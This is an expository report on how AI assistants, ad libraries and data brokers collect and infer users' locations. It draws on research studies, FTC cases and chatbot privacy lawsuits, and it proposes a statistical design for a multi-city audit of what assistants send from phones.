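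Recording traffic while asking the questions helps show where a remembered location came from. If the city appears in the traffic again just before the answer, the device or browser supplied it. If it doesn't, and the researchers have ruled out the explanations in the table, the company probably kept the location on a server.

### What Priva-See inferred from 465 phones

A model can also infer facts that the user never stated. Radway and colleagues measured how often such inferences are right. Their research app, Priva-See, collected data from the phones of 465 people in the United States. It used language models to draw conclusions about each person, then asked that person to rate the conclusions.

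Participants gave the app access to their location, contacts, calendar, photos and, on iPhones, reminders. The app uploaded their current location, up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and ten photos. To find revealing photos, it prioritised screenshots, pictures the user had marked as favourites, and pictures in folders whose names contained words such as "private" or "secret".

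One open model from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B, analysed the text and location data, and another, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, analysed the photos. A further step picked five inferences for each participant, favouring those that seemed sensitive, specific and likely to be true. The whole process took less than three minutes on average.

Participants rated 48.8 percent of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7 percent as somewhat accurate. They rated 17.8 percent as extremely inaccurate, and the rest fell in between. Location was the most common subject, appearing in almost a quarter of the inferences.

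The models also explained each inference, so the researchers could compare accuracy by the type of data in the explanation. Four types gave the best results:

| Data mentioned in the explanation | Accurate inferences |
|---|---|
| Area codes of contacts' phone numbers | 62.3 percent |
| Calendar entries and reminders | 59.3 percent |
| Contacts | 53.9 percent |
| Screenshots | 52.9 percent |

These percentages cover inferences on any subject, so the figure for area codes, for example, doesn't mean that the models used contacts to locate 62.3 percent of people. A model's explanation may also leave out some of the data that influenced its answer.

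The phone's location appeared in 36.3 percent of explanations, more than any other type of data, but it wasn't among the four most accurate types. The models guessed participants' income, politics or religion from their neighbourhoods, and some participants were exceptions, which is probably one reason for the lower accuracy. Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of all the errors. People with low incomes were overrepresented in the study, which may have made this error more common.

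Radway and colleagues compare their results with an earlier finding that data brokers were right about a person's gender and age group only 24.4 percent of the time. The comparison favors Priva-See, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while Priva-See could choose the five statements it was most confident about. Many of those statements were also easy to satisfy. About 24 percent referred to "you or someone close to you", and some would fit a large part of the population, such as the claim that the participant was a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income.

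The study had no control like the one Vekaria and colleagues used. Researchers could add a simple one by showing some participants inferences from a stranger's phone. If those participants rated 20 percent of the inferences as accurate, for example, researchers would know how much of Priva-See's success came from statements that suit almost anyone. This control would require the stranger's consent and careful removal of names.

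Some results were too specific to be general statements, though. Priva-See reported one participant's car insurance policy number, which it had read in a photo. Exact addresses appeared in 1.9 percent of the inferences, or roughly 44.

A company could probably make more accurate inferences than Priva-See, which used models not trained specifically for this task and only ten photos per person. Radway and colleagues therefore regard its accuracy as a lower bound. This is reasonable for a company with more data and better models, but the result doesn't show that any particular assistant makes such inferences.

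### How people reacted to the inferences

Before and after using Priva-See, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app each permission. Comfort fell for all four. The published model estimates how far the odds of choosing a higher comfort level fell for a participant with average ratings of the inferences. Converted from its logarithmic scale, the results are:

| Permission | Fall in the odds | 95 percent confidence interval |
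|---|---|---|
| Photos | 68 percent | 57 to 76 percent |
| Calendar and reminders | 56 percent | 41 to 67 percent |
| Location | 52 percent | 37 to 63 percent |
| Contacts | 40 percent | 40 to 41 percent |

Suppose someone had a 50 percent chance of saying they were at least somewhat comfortable sharing photos. A 68 percent fall in the odds would reduce that chance to about 24 percent. For location, the chance would fall from 50 percent to about 32 percent.

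The interval for contacts is implausibly narrow. Its standard error is about one-fiftieth the size of the others, even though the number of people is the same, so it was probably miscalculated. Comfort with sharing contacts may well have fallen, but the true uncertainty is likely much greater than the interval suggests.

In written answers, 52 percent of participants said they would change how they grant permissions. Others said they were already careful, and 13 people said they had become more comfortable with sharing. The researchers note that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please them. The researchers also asked about intentions right after a striking demonstration and didn't check anyone's settings later.

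Participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate inferences but with 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about the consequences of false information. One, whose income Priva-See had overestimated, didn't want tax officials or a burglar to make the same mistake.

### Location without a location permission

Priva-See can't show how well a model would locate people who refuse the location permission, because every participant had to grant it. Some of the exact addresses probably came from the phone's coordinates, which the server converted into addresses. To test whether the model can locate people without those coordinates, researchers would have to repeat the study without the location permission, remove the coordinates stored in photos, and ask participants whether the model had found their city or street.

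Individual examples still show how other data can reveal a location. From a photo of an identity card, Priva-See inferred that a participant lived in a particular correctional facility. A calendar entry gave the time and department of a court appearance. A screenshot of an electricity bill showed the company and the state. Participants rated the first two inferences as accurate, and neither explanation mentioned the phone's coordinates.

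Text alone can be enough to infer personal details. Vekaria and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues in which a language model predicted private attributes from people's online posts. Its first guess was right 85 percent of the time. This figure covers private attributes in general, so it doesn't show how accurately the model inferred location. Models have improved greatly since then, and an assistant with access to messages and a calendar has much more information than a few public posts provide.

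Refusing the location permission therefore helps mainly against an app that has little other data, such as a weather app.

The data can also expose people who never used the assistant and had no chance to refuse a permission on the user's phone. A contact entry may include a friend's address, and a calendar may show when a child is at school. Almost 10 percent of Priva-See's inferences concerned a participant's family or relationships, and 2.2 percent concerned a child.

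### What a rule about GPS coordinates would miss

A rule that forbids an assistant's maker from storing or sharing GPS coordinates without separate consent would cover the coordinates that Priva-See uploaded, but it might not cover the street address that its server produced from them. It would not cover "I live in Beverly Hills", the photo of the identity card or the court appointment, so a company could comply and still keep a record of where the user lives.

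A broader rule could define location data by what it reveals, whatever its source. A street address would then receive the same protection as the building's coordinates. But almost any photo or message might reveal a place, and the company may not know whether it does until a model has analysed it. A rule that covered every such item from the start would apply to nearly everything a user gives an assistant.

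It may be more practical to regulate the inference as well as the raw data. Stricter protection would begin when a company's system works out or records where someone lives, works or plans to be. Radway and colleagues similarly recommend asking separately for access to data and for permission to infer sensitive facts from it. They also suggest that phones show users the likely inferences before they grant access.

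According to Radway and colleagues, Google's policy forbids handling personal data without legally required consent, but an app like Priva-See has consent to read the data. They found no Google policy that specifically bans using Gemini to extract private facts from that data, and no explicit ban in Apple's rules for the on-device model it offers developers.

A rule about inferences would be harder to enforce than one about coordinates. Auditors can search traffic for a latitude and longitude, but an inference may exist only on a company's server. They can sometimes expose an inference by questioning the assistant, as when it names a city the user revealed weeks earlier on another device. If it doesn't name the city, only the company's records can show whether the information is still stored.

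## Evidence from brokers, regulators and courts

A recording of a phone's traffic includes only data exchanged between the phone and the servers it contacts directly. If one of those servers sends the user's location elsewhere, as in a chatbot's map search or an ad auction, the recording doesn't include that transfer. Radway and colleagues point out that app stores can't see these transfers either and so rely on developers' declarations.

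Evidence about these later transfers has to come from the companies' own records. Some of these become public when hackers leak them, a regulator investigates or a lawsuit forces a company to hand them over. Users can also ask a company for the data it holds about them.

### The Gravy Analytics breach

Gravy Analytics is an American data broker that buys location data from other companies and resells it. Its subsidiary Venntel sells to government contractors and other public-sector customers. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc*, the two companies claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices.

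On 4 January 2025 Gravy discovered that someone had broken into its cloud storage and taken files, according to the *Notification of a Personal Data Breach to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority* (2025) from its parent company, Unacast. The hackers posted samples online and threatened to publish the rest unless Gravy paid a ransom. Reuters' *Location tracking company Unacast tells Norway its data was hacked, broadcaster says* (2025) reports that experts thought the leaked data looked genuine.

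One leaked file listed thousands of apps that Gravy's data appeared to come from, including Tinder, Candy Crush and several pregnancy trackers. Many of the developers told journalists they had no relationship with Gravy. The developer of Muslim Pro, a prayer app, said it showed ads through several networks but did not authorise them to collect users' location.

The developers may well have been telling the truth. *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker* (Sherman, 2025) describes several ways the data could have reached Gravy. Some developers sell location data themselves, through a broker's SDK or from their own servers. But an SDK's owner may also sell the data without telling the developer, or a company bidding in ad auctions may save the bid requests and sell them.

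At least some of Gravy's data probably came from ad auctions. Sherman cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Mobilewalla, the broker that kept data from auctions it lost, had supplied Gravy with location data from auctions. Mobilewalla's chief executive also acknowledged to the US Senate that some of the company's location data had reached law enforcement through Venntel, according to MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data*. Unacast says in its later privacy policy that it doesn't collect data from ad auctions and asks its partners not to supply any.

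An app's presence on the list doesn't prove that it sent GPS coordinates. The developers of two of the pregnancy apps, Momly and 280days, declare on Google Play that the apps may share device identifiers for advertising, but they don't mention location. Their declarations could be incomplete, or an ad company could have estimated the location from the phone's IP address. A tester could set the phone's GPS and IP address to different cities to help determine which one the location came from.

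Even then, the tester would know the first company to receive the data and, from the leak, a company that held it later, but not the companies in between.

### What the FTC found in Gravy's paperwork

The FTC announced a settlement with Gravy and Venntel a month before the breach. Its complaint draws mainly on Gravy's documents, such as sales material and the questionnaires it sent to suppliers.

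Gravy asked its suppliers how they obtained users' consent. One replied that its apps asked for consent wherever the rules required it, but didn't say where that was. Another said that users agreed to share their data with named third parties, and Gravy knew it was not one of them. According to the FTC, Gravy kept using data from both. A third supplier sent a sample consent screen that began "Let's get you some cash" and asked for location to show nearby shops and offers. The screen didn't mention that data brokers or government customers might receive the data.

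The sales material showed that Gravy then sorted people into more than 1,100 groups, such as "New Parents/Expecting", each a list of advertising identifiers. It also gave customers lists of devices that had been at breast cancer events or at particular churches. A phone test might have caught the cashback app sending coordinates to a supplier, but it could not have revealed these later uses, because the traffic would have looked the same if the supplier had used the coordinates only to find nearby offers.

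The complaint somewhat overstates how precise the data was. In its documentation, Gravy asked for coordinates with at least five decimal places, which the FTC says is enough to identify the room a person is in. Five decimal places correspond to steps of about a metre, but a phone's reading is rarely that accurate, so the data could often identify a building but rarely a room.

The FTC alleged three unfair practices:

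- selling data that revealed visits to sensitive places;
- collecting and using location data without checking that people had consented;
- selling sensitive inferences drawn from the data, such as a person's likely religion or medical condition.

The third is important for AI assistants because it treats an inference as a possible harm in itself. Not all of the FTC's commissioners accepted this reasoning. In the parallel case against Mobilewalla, Andrew Ferguson agreed that collecting data from ad auctions was unfair but not that creating audience groups was unlawful, MediaPost reports. That case was the first in which the FTC called it unlawful to compile people's location data from ad auctions, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Settles With Data Brokers That Sold Political, Pregnancy Info* (2024).

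The FTC (2025) voted 5-0 to approve the final Gravy order, days after news of the breach. The order bars both companies from selling or using sensitive location data, with a limited exception for law enforcement and national security that matters for a company like Venntel. As the FTC explained when it proposed the order, the companies must also check that their suppliers have users' consent. They must delete their historic location data unless they make it anonymous or non-sensitive, or have consent to keep it. Each later violation could cost them up to $51,744.

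The order can't recover the files that the hackers took. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Because Gravy settled, no court tested the evidence or ruled on whether the allegations were true.

### InMobi and the Wi-Fi workaround

The FTC's 2016 case against InMobi concerned tracking that a phone test could have partly detected. According to the FTC, InMobi's ad library located people who had refused the location permission. It worked like this:

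1. When a user allowed location access, the library recorded the phone's coordinates and the Wi-Fi networks around it.
2. InMobi combined these records into a database of where each network was.
3. When another user refused location access, the library still read the names and identifiers of nearby networks.
4. InMobi looked those networks up in its database and worked out where the phone was.

Searching the traffic for coordinates would probably have missed this. Searching for the identifiers of nearby Wi-Fi networks could have caught the third step, but not the fourth if it took place on InMobi's servers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Settles with Major Ad Platform for Deceptive Location Tracking via Wi-Fi*, an outside report documented the method in 2014. InMobi continued using it until December 2015, after the FTC had begun investigating.

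The FTC's main evidence of deception was InMobi's guide for developers. In it, InMobi told developers that the library tracked location only if the app had access to it and the user had opted in. Developers who relied on the guide gave their users false information. Developers who relied on BidMachine's documentation before its correction in 2026 could have done the same. The FTC held that a company can be liable for misleading other businesses if this ultimately affects consumers.

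InMobi had also tracked children without their parents' consent. Thousands of developers had ticked a box to say their apps were for children, but InMobi collected location from those apps anyway. This broke a separate children's privacy law and led to a $4 million penalty, which the FTC reduced to $950,000 because of InMobi's finances. The settlement also required InMobi to get people's express consent before collecting their location, respect their phone settings, and undergo an independent audit every two years for 20 years.

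Those audits should continue. Android now requires the location permission for access to nearby Wi-Fi data, so apps can no longer use that data to get around the permission. But EFF found that InMobi, whose library still sends location by default, also encourages developers to request Wi-Fi information. The permission prompt names the app, not InMobi, so it's debatable whether accepting it gives InMobi express consent. EFF argues that app permissions alone can't show meaningful consent to collection by ad libraries.

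### Lawsuits over trackers in chatbots

Several American users have sued chatbot makers over the kind of tracking that researchers found on chatbot websites. The suits are class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. As of the latest available reports, no court in the four cases below had ruled on whether the alleged tracking took place.

| Case | Main allegation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
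| **Noel v. Perplexity, Meta and Google** | Perplexity sent prompts, email addresses and conversation links to Meta and Google | Filed 31 March 2026; withdrawn 1 May |
| **Lim v. OpenAI** | ChatGPT's website sent queries and identifying details to Meta and Google | Filed 5 May 2026; withdrawn 13 May |
| **Couture v. OpenAI** | ChatGPT's website sent conversation topics, email addresses and identifiers to Meta and Google | Filed 13 May 2026; OpenAI was seeking dismissal in August |
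| **Gemini users v. Google** | Google used Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls | Dismissed in July 2026, with permission to amend |

The Perplexity complaint makes the most detailed technical claims. According to PPC Land's *Lawsuit claims Perplexity shared AI chat data with Google and Meta secretly* (2026), it alleges that trackers captured the first prompt of each conversation, even in Incognito mode. For people without a subscription, the conversation's URL allegedly contained the prompt and gave anyone with the link access to the whole conversation. The complaint also alleges that Perplexity used Meta's Conversions API, which sends data directly from a company's servers to Meta's, so a browser recording would not capture it.

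Google responded that businesses manage the data they collect and are responsible for informing users. The plaintiff withdrew the case before any defendant answered the complaint, and he can file it again (PPC Land, *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain*, 2026).

The published measurements support only part of this complaint. The IMDEA team found that Perplexity had sent conversation addresses to Meta until 3 April, three days after the suit began. None of the three research teams found Perplexity's website sending titles or prompts to other companies. But at least two of them ran their tests in May, so their results are weak evidence of what the site did before the lawsuit.

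The first case against OpenAI was one of the earliest federal lawsuits over the disclosure of what people type into chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). In *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, the newsletter writer p4sc4l (2026) reports that the case was withdrawn and argues that plaintiffs in such cases must prove the trackers received the content of prompts, or something meaningful derived from it, not just routine analytics data.

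Amargo Couture filed her case the same day. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* (2026), she used ChatGPT to research her health and finances. Her allegation about conversation topics has some independent support. Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT's website sending conversation titles to Meta that same month, though they did not find it sending exact prompts.

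OpenAI argues that Couture consented because its terms and privacy policy tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI can argue this without conceding that it disclosed anything, because at this stage an American court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

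The Gemini case shows how hard it is to sue over data that stays on a company's servers. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge dismissed it partly because the users had not been specific enough about what data Google had accessed. Users can record their browser sending a prompt to Meta, but they may have nothing to record when Gemini reads an email that Google already stores. The same problem could affect a newer suit that alleges people at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations, described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

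A case that survives an early attempt to dismiss it can reach discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. A case against OpenX, an advertising company, survived such an attempt in January 2026, when a judge let nearly all the tracking claims proceed (National Law Review's *Cross Site Tracking Survives* (2026)). Discovery in a chatbot case could produce server logs that show where location data went, although courts often let companies keep such records confidential.

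At least one similar case has reached a verdict. In August 2025 a federal jury found that Meta had violated California's privacy law by collecting sensitive health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, PPC Land reports. Meta received the data through its SDK in the app. The verdict shows that a company can be held liable for what its code collects inside someone else's app, though it doesn't show that any chatbot did the same.

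### South Korea's inquiry into DeepSeek

Regulators can also question an AI company directly. In April 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which DeepSeek had sent to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance. The prompts would have included any address or neighbourhood that a user had typed.

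DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience. The commission considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped it that month. The commission also told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts deleted.

This is stronger evidence than the complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity, because the commission examined the service and heard the company's explanation before reaching its conclusion. It established who received the prompts and what DeepSeek said they were for, but the commission couldn't guarantee that DeepSeek would stop sending data to ByteDance in other ways. In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues found DeepSeek's website sending conversation titles to ByteDance. They tested the site from the United States, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek broke its commitment in South Korea.

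### Location in chatbot advertising

Chatbot makers that sell ads have the same commercial reason as ad networks to use location. Perplexity began testing ads in November 2024 and told advertisers that it would not share users' personal information with them, according to PPC Land. Meta started using conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads in December 2025, although not in every country. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that it matched them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads, and that advertisers could not see users' chats. These descriptions focus on what people say to the chatbot, which can include where they are.

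A chatbot maker could also target ads by location without giving anyone's location to an advertiser. The advertiser would choose an area, and the maker would use its own servers to select users there. Neither a traffic recording nor a data broker's files would reveal this targeting. But if an advertiser shows a particular ad only in one neighbourhood, it can still infer that anyone who clicks on it is probably there.

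The evidence that chatbot makers pass precise location to advertisers is therefore much more limited than the evidence about ad libraries. In the clearest recorded transfer of coordinates from a chatbot app, Claude's Android app sent them to Sift Science, a fraud-detection company.

### Asking a company for your own data

Users in many countries can legally require a company to show them the data it holds about them. Under Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must give them a copy of their data and explain why it uses the data, how long it expects to keep it and where it got any data that didn't come from them. It normally has a month to reply and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

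The company must also say who has received the data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who ask are entitled to the recipients' identities, not just categories such as "advertisers". Exceptions apply, for example if the company can't identify the recipients. California's privacy law also gives people a right to their data, but it generally requires companies to disclose only the categories of third parties they share it with.

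A tester could use such a request to look beyond the first server. Suppose a recording shows a chatbot app sending precise coordinates to its maker at 10:02 on Monday. The tester then asks the maker for all the data linked to the account and compares the reply with the recording:

| Recording | Company's reply | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates sent | Same coordinates listed | The company stored them |
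| Coordinates sent | Only a city listed | The company reduced their precision, or left out the original |
| Coordinates sent | No location listed | The company deleted them, stored them separately from the account, or gave an incomplete reply |
| No location sent | Location listed | The company inferred it or got it from another source |

The last row could be especially useful for Gemini, which may receive a location from Google Maps without the phone sending it again. The list of recipients could also reveal a mapping company that the phone never contacted. The tester could then send that company a request too, though the company may hold the search without anything linking it to the user.

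If a user turns off Gemini's history, Google keeps conversations for 72 hours, so they could be gone long before a reply to the request is due. The tester should therefore send the request right after the test and note when each piece of data left the phone.

Some data is hard to request even if the company still has it. Apple doesn't link the approximate locations it stores from Siri to the user's account, so it may be unable to find one person's records. That protects users but prevents them from checking what Apple stored. A broker like Gravy may know a person only by an advertising identifier, which the person would have to supply and show is theirs. Companies can also ask for proof of identity when they reasonably doubt who is making the request, which makes requests difficult for testers who use invented identities.

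Many companies don't answer subject access requests properly. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, sent requests to the makers of 225 apps popular in Germany in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. In each round, 19 to 26 percent were unreachable or didn't reply. The share that fulfilled the request ranged from 15 to 53 percent. These figures are old and don't cover today's AI assistants, but they are a good reason not to treat location data missing from a company's answer as proof that the company never had it.

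## How a multi-city audit of AI assistants could be run

Nobody appears to have published an audit that records what AI assistants send from phones in several cities. One of the closest studies, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), compared Google's AI-written search summaries in five US cities, using 528 queries about pregnancy and baby care, and found no significant differences. But it did not examine the data sent to Google. Advice on baby care rarely depends on where the parent lives, so Google could have received a precise location with every query without the summaries changing.

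*Invisible to the Machine* (2026) tested restaurant recommendations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity through their APIs, the interfaces that software developers use. The researchers wrote the location into each question, so no phone had to supply it. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) examined 16 Android apps that together requested 62 different permissions. The University of Naples Federico II's *MIRAGE-GenAI-2025* dataset contains traffic that people generated with the Android apps of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, but it is meant for general traffic analysis. Jazlan and colleagues left mobile apps out of their chatbot tests, as did Bekos and colleagues.

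A multi-city audit would have to combine these methods with the ones researchers developed for ad libraries. The following design does this for a hypothetical test, using illustrative numbers.

### Cities, permissions and requests

The test varies the city, the location permission and the request. It runs in five cities, with the permission set to off, approximate or precise. The tester makes a request that needs a location ("Find a pharmacy near me"), makes one that doesn't ("What is 17 times 23?"), or opens the assistant and then leaves the phone alone. Repeating every combination ten times takes 5 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 450 sessions per assistant.

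All five cities should be in one country, at least at first. Chouaki and colleagues found that for any two of their five countries, only 38 to 50 percent of globally popular websites loaded the same set of trackers. A difference between Houston and Berlin could therefore come from the law, the local advertising market or, on an iPhone, even a different version of Siri. New York, Los Angeles, Houston, Albuquerque and Lincoln would be a sensible choice because they range from very large to fairly small, and Hu and colleagues used all five to test ad networks.

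Apple's privacy labels can help auditors choose which assistants to test. Surfshark reports that among the chatbots it compared, only Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot and Perplexity declare that they collect precise location. The audit should also include some that don't, because precise coordinates in their traffic would raise questions about the label as well as the app. It should include Claude's Android app because that app has sent coordinates to a fraud-detection company.

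The tester should also run one ordinary app that is known to leak location through the same sessions. QR Scanner would do, since EFF recorded it sending precise coordinates to BidMachine. If the equipment misses that leak, the tester can't trust it when it finds no leak from an assistant. The developer may have changed the app since EFF's test, so the tester would first need to confirm with a separate method that it still leaks.

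### Preparing the phones

Five phones run at the same time, one for each city, so that the time of day can't explain a difference between cities. The phones swap cities between rounds so that a fault in the phone first assigned to Houston, for example, isn't mistaken for an effect of the city.

Each session starts with a new account and a freshly installed copy of the same app version. The phone's GPS position and internet address both point to the session's city. Each session is given a planted position within that city that no other session uses. If that position turns up in the traffic, the tester knows which session it came from, even if the phone sends it much later.

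Some transfers may happen late. According to *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, an iPhone held some location data for hours, and some for about two days, before uploading it. It uploaded sensor data, including GPS positions, only when the researcher took it on car journeys. A stationary test could miss such transfers, so some idle sessions should simulate a drive and continue for at least two days.

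The distance needed between planted positions depends on the location permission. With precise location, points 300 metres apart are easy to distinguish even if the app rounds its coordinates to three decimals. With approximate location, the points need to be several kilometres apart, and even then the tester may identify only the part of the city.

Matching the internet address is hard. Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026), in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, checked 221 addresses from four VPN companies. They looked up each address in a location database, then measured how quickly it responded to a computer in the advertised city. Twenty-four addresses failed the first check and another 24 failed the second, so the researchers discarded more than a fifth of the total. Their speed test allowed a distance of up to about 200 kilometres, which is precise enough to confirm a country but not to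 distinguish New York from Philadelphia.

A fake GPS position can also be easy to detect. In *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification* (2026), researchers used Android's developer options to change a phone's reported position from Tokyo to Miami. The jump of about 10,000 kilometres was implausible, and so was the reported accuracy of 0.01 metres, which is far better than any ordinary phone can manage. A tester should set the position before opening the assistant and give it a believable accuracy, such as 12 metres.

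Nearby Wi-Fi is the hardest location clue to hide from a phone's maker. In the iPhone study, a phone with location switched off still sent Apple its router's hardware address 97 times in 27 hours. Apple could look up that address and find that the phones in all five "cities" were in the same laboratory. Girish and colleagues dealt with a related problem on Android by feeding apps invented networks. Spoofed positions are probably good enough for chatbot apps, but putting a real phone in each city would be safer for Siri, or for Gemini on a Google phone.

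### Searching for a position in all its forms

Suppose a session's planted position is latitude 40.7580 and longitude −73.9855, in Times Square. The phone could send it in any of these forms:

| Form | Value in the traffic |
|---|---|
| Full coordinates | 40.7580, −73.9855 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 40.76, −73.99 |
| Multiplied by ten million | 407580000, −739855000 |
| Shifted to avoid negative numbers, then multiplied by 10,000 | 1307580, 1060145 |
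| Square on a standard web map at zoom level 15 | Column 9649, row 12314 |
| Words | Times Square, or a street address or postcode |

Apple uses a version of the fourth form for some downloads, in which the numbers give the corner of the area around the phone rather than the phone's position. The tester should therefore look for more than exact matches, by converting every plausible pair of numbers back into a position and measuring its distance from the planted one.

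The search also has to cover encoded and hashed data. Jazlan and colleagues looked for each item in several standard encodings and as the output of eleven hash functions. For a location, the tester would have to hash each rounded version of the coordinates separately.

Some traffic has no readable labels. In the iPhone study, two AI models tried to work out the format of Apple's location messages from the phone's software. Claude Opus 4.8 got 1,069 of 7,788 data fields wrong, and Codex GPT Sol 5.6 got 1,980 wrong. Nearly all the errors produced plausible results without any warning. A decoding program Claude wrote was reliable, but only after the researcher had tested it on messages whose format he already knew. Auditors can use AI in the same way and also check the results against the planted positions. If a field called "latitude" doesn't contain the planted latitude, something has probably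 gone wrong.

For screen-operating agents, the tester runs text recognition on every uploaded image and searches the result for the planted address and nearby street names. This is easier with a few agents. Cen and colleagues list one, mobile-use, that takes in both screenshots and the accessibility tree, a text description of what is on the screen. The tester can search the tree directly, without text recognition.

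Finally, the tester sorts the recipients into first, platform and third parties. It is best to do this by company, because Singh and colleagues found that the choice of VPN changed a website's server addresses, and even the countries they were in, but had much less effect on which organisations ran them. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) links apps to the tracking libraries inside them, which could help identify the code responsible for a transfer.

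Correctly identifying the company that owns an address may not show who else receives the data. On ChatGPT's website, Jazlan and colleagues saw data sent to a chatgpt.com address with fields related to two outside services, Datadog and Statsig. They counted it as first-party traffic because of the address. An audit should flag such cases separately, since the assistant's maker may forward the data from its own server.

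### Over-collection as a measure

The main result for each assistant is its over-collection rate:

**over-collection rate = sessions that sent a location ÷ all sessions in which the request needed none**

If an assistant sends a location in 6 of 50 arithmetic sessions, its rate is 12 percent. With so few sessions, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 24 percent. The audit calculates a separate rate for idle sessions, because sending a location is harder to justify when the user has made no request.

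The calculation has to leave out the IP address sent with every internet connection, or every assistant would score 100 percent. But if an app works out a city from that address and writes it into a message, as the browser assistant Harpa did with London, the session counts as sending an approximate location. Precise and approximate locations need separate rates, and so does each kind of recipient.

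Each session counts once, no matter how often the assistant repeats a transmission, so one frequent recipient can't dominate the total the way LKQD did in the ad-network study.

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) offers a more elaborate measure for the requests that AI agents send to outside tools. For each private item, it multiplies three numbers: the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4; its exposure, from 0.2 for software on the device to 1 for an outside company with no contract; and a third number that is 1 if the tool could have done without the item and 0 if it needed it. The "privacy cost" is the sum of these products. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, and the agent sends a weather service the name of a cancer hospital (4), its street address (3) and its postcode (3), for a privacy cost of 10. Sending "New York, NY" would have scored 0, because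 a forecast needs the city.

Under this system, unneeded coordinates would get a penalty of 1.5 if sent to the assistant's own maker and 3 if sent to an unknown advertiser. The simple rate doesn't distinguish between the two. But the weights depend on judgement, and a reader can't tell what a penalty of 1.5 means without looking them up. An audit could publish the simple rate first and use the penalty to rank assistants with similar rates.

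### What 450 sessions can detect

Each combination of permission and request has only ten sessions per city. Pooling the five cities gives 50, which is enough to find fairly uncommon leaks.

Suppose an assistant leaks the location in 5 percent of sessions. The chance that all 50 sessions are clean is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so the audit would have about a 92 percent chance of catching the leak at least once.

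If none of the 50 sessions leaks, the tester can still calculate an upper bound on the true leak rate. A rate of 5.8 percent would produce 50 clean sessions only one time in twenty, so 5.8 percent is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. An assistant that leaks in one of every 20 sessions could therefore show no leaks in the test, yet leak a great many times across millions of users.

| Clean sessions | Chance of having caught a 5 percent leak | Upper bound on the true rate |
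|---|---|---|
| 10 (one city) | 40 percent | 26 percent |
| 50 (five cities) | 92 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 299 | Almost 100 percent | 1.0 percent |

Raising the repeats from ten to twelve would give 60 sessions per condition and lower the bound to just under 5 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about six times as many sessions as the original design.

The first row of the table shows why comparisons between cities need caution. Suppose an assistant leaked location in five of ten sessions in New York and one of ten in Lincoln. If the two cities had the same underlying rate, chance would still produce a gap at least that big about 14 percent of the time. This design can show that an assistant sends location when it shouldn't, but showing that it does so more often in one city than another would take many more repeats.

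These calculations assume that the search finds every leak. If it finds only 80 percent of them, the chance of catching a 5 percent leak falls to 87 percent and the upper bound rises to 7.3 percent. The pharmacy sessions help to reveal missed leaks, because many assistants should send some form of the position when a user asks for a pharmacy with precise location allowed. If the search finds nothing there either, the assistant may be using an encoding or a route that the tester can't see, and finding nothing in the arithmetic sessions is then only weak evidence that the assistant sent no location.

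If the planted position is unique, one match is enough to show a leak. Requiring a match on every visit, as Chouaki and colleagues did, or in most runs, as Vekaria and colleagues did, would miss rare leaks. A leak that occurs in 5 percent of sessions would appear in all three sessions of a test only about once in 8,000 tests.

### When sessions are not independent

The calculation treats each session as a separate draw, like a roll of the dice. Real assistants can break this assumption in several ways.

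Companies often test new features on a fraction of their users. The iPhone study found that Apple's location software assigns phones to such experiments. If an assistant's maker turned on extra location logging for 5 percent of accounts, an audit that used a new account for each of its 50 sessions would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the tester instead created one account per city and used it for all ten repeats, the audit would include only five accounts, and the chance would fall to 23 percent. If the maker assigned experiments by phone instead of by account, an audit with five phones would also have a 23 percent chance, however many accounts the tester created.

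But 450 new accounts per assistant is a lot. Services may ask for a phone number each time, and a burst of registrations could trigger fraud checks, which can themselves collect location. A smaller plan uses 50 accounts, ten in each city. Each account goes through all nine combinations of permission and request once, in random order, so every combination is still tested on 50 accounts.

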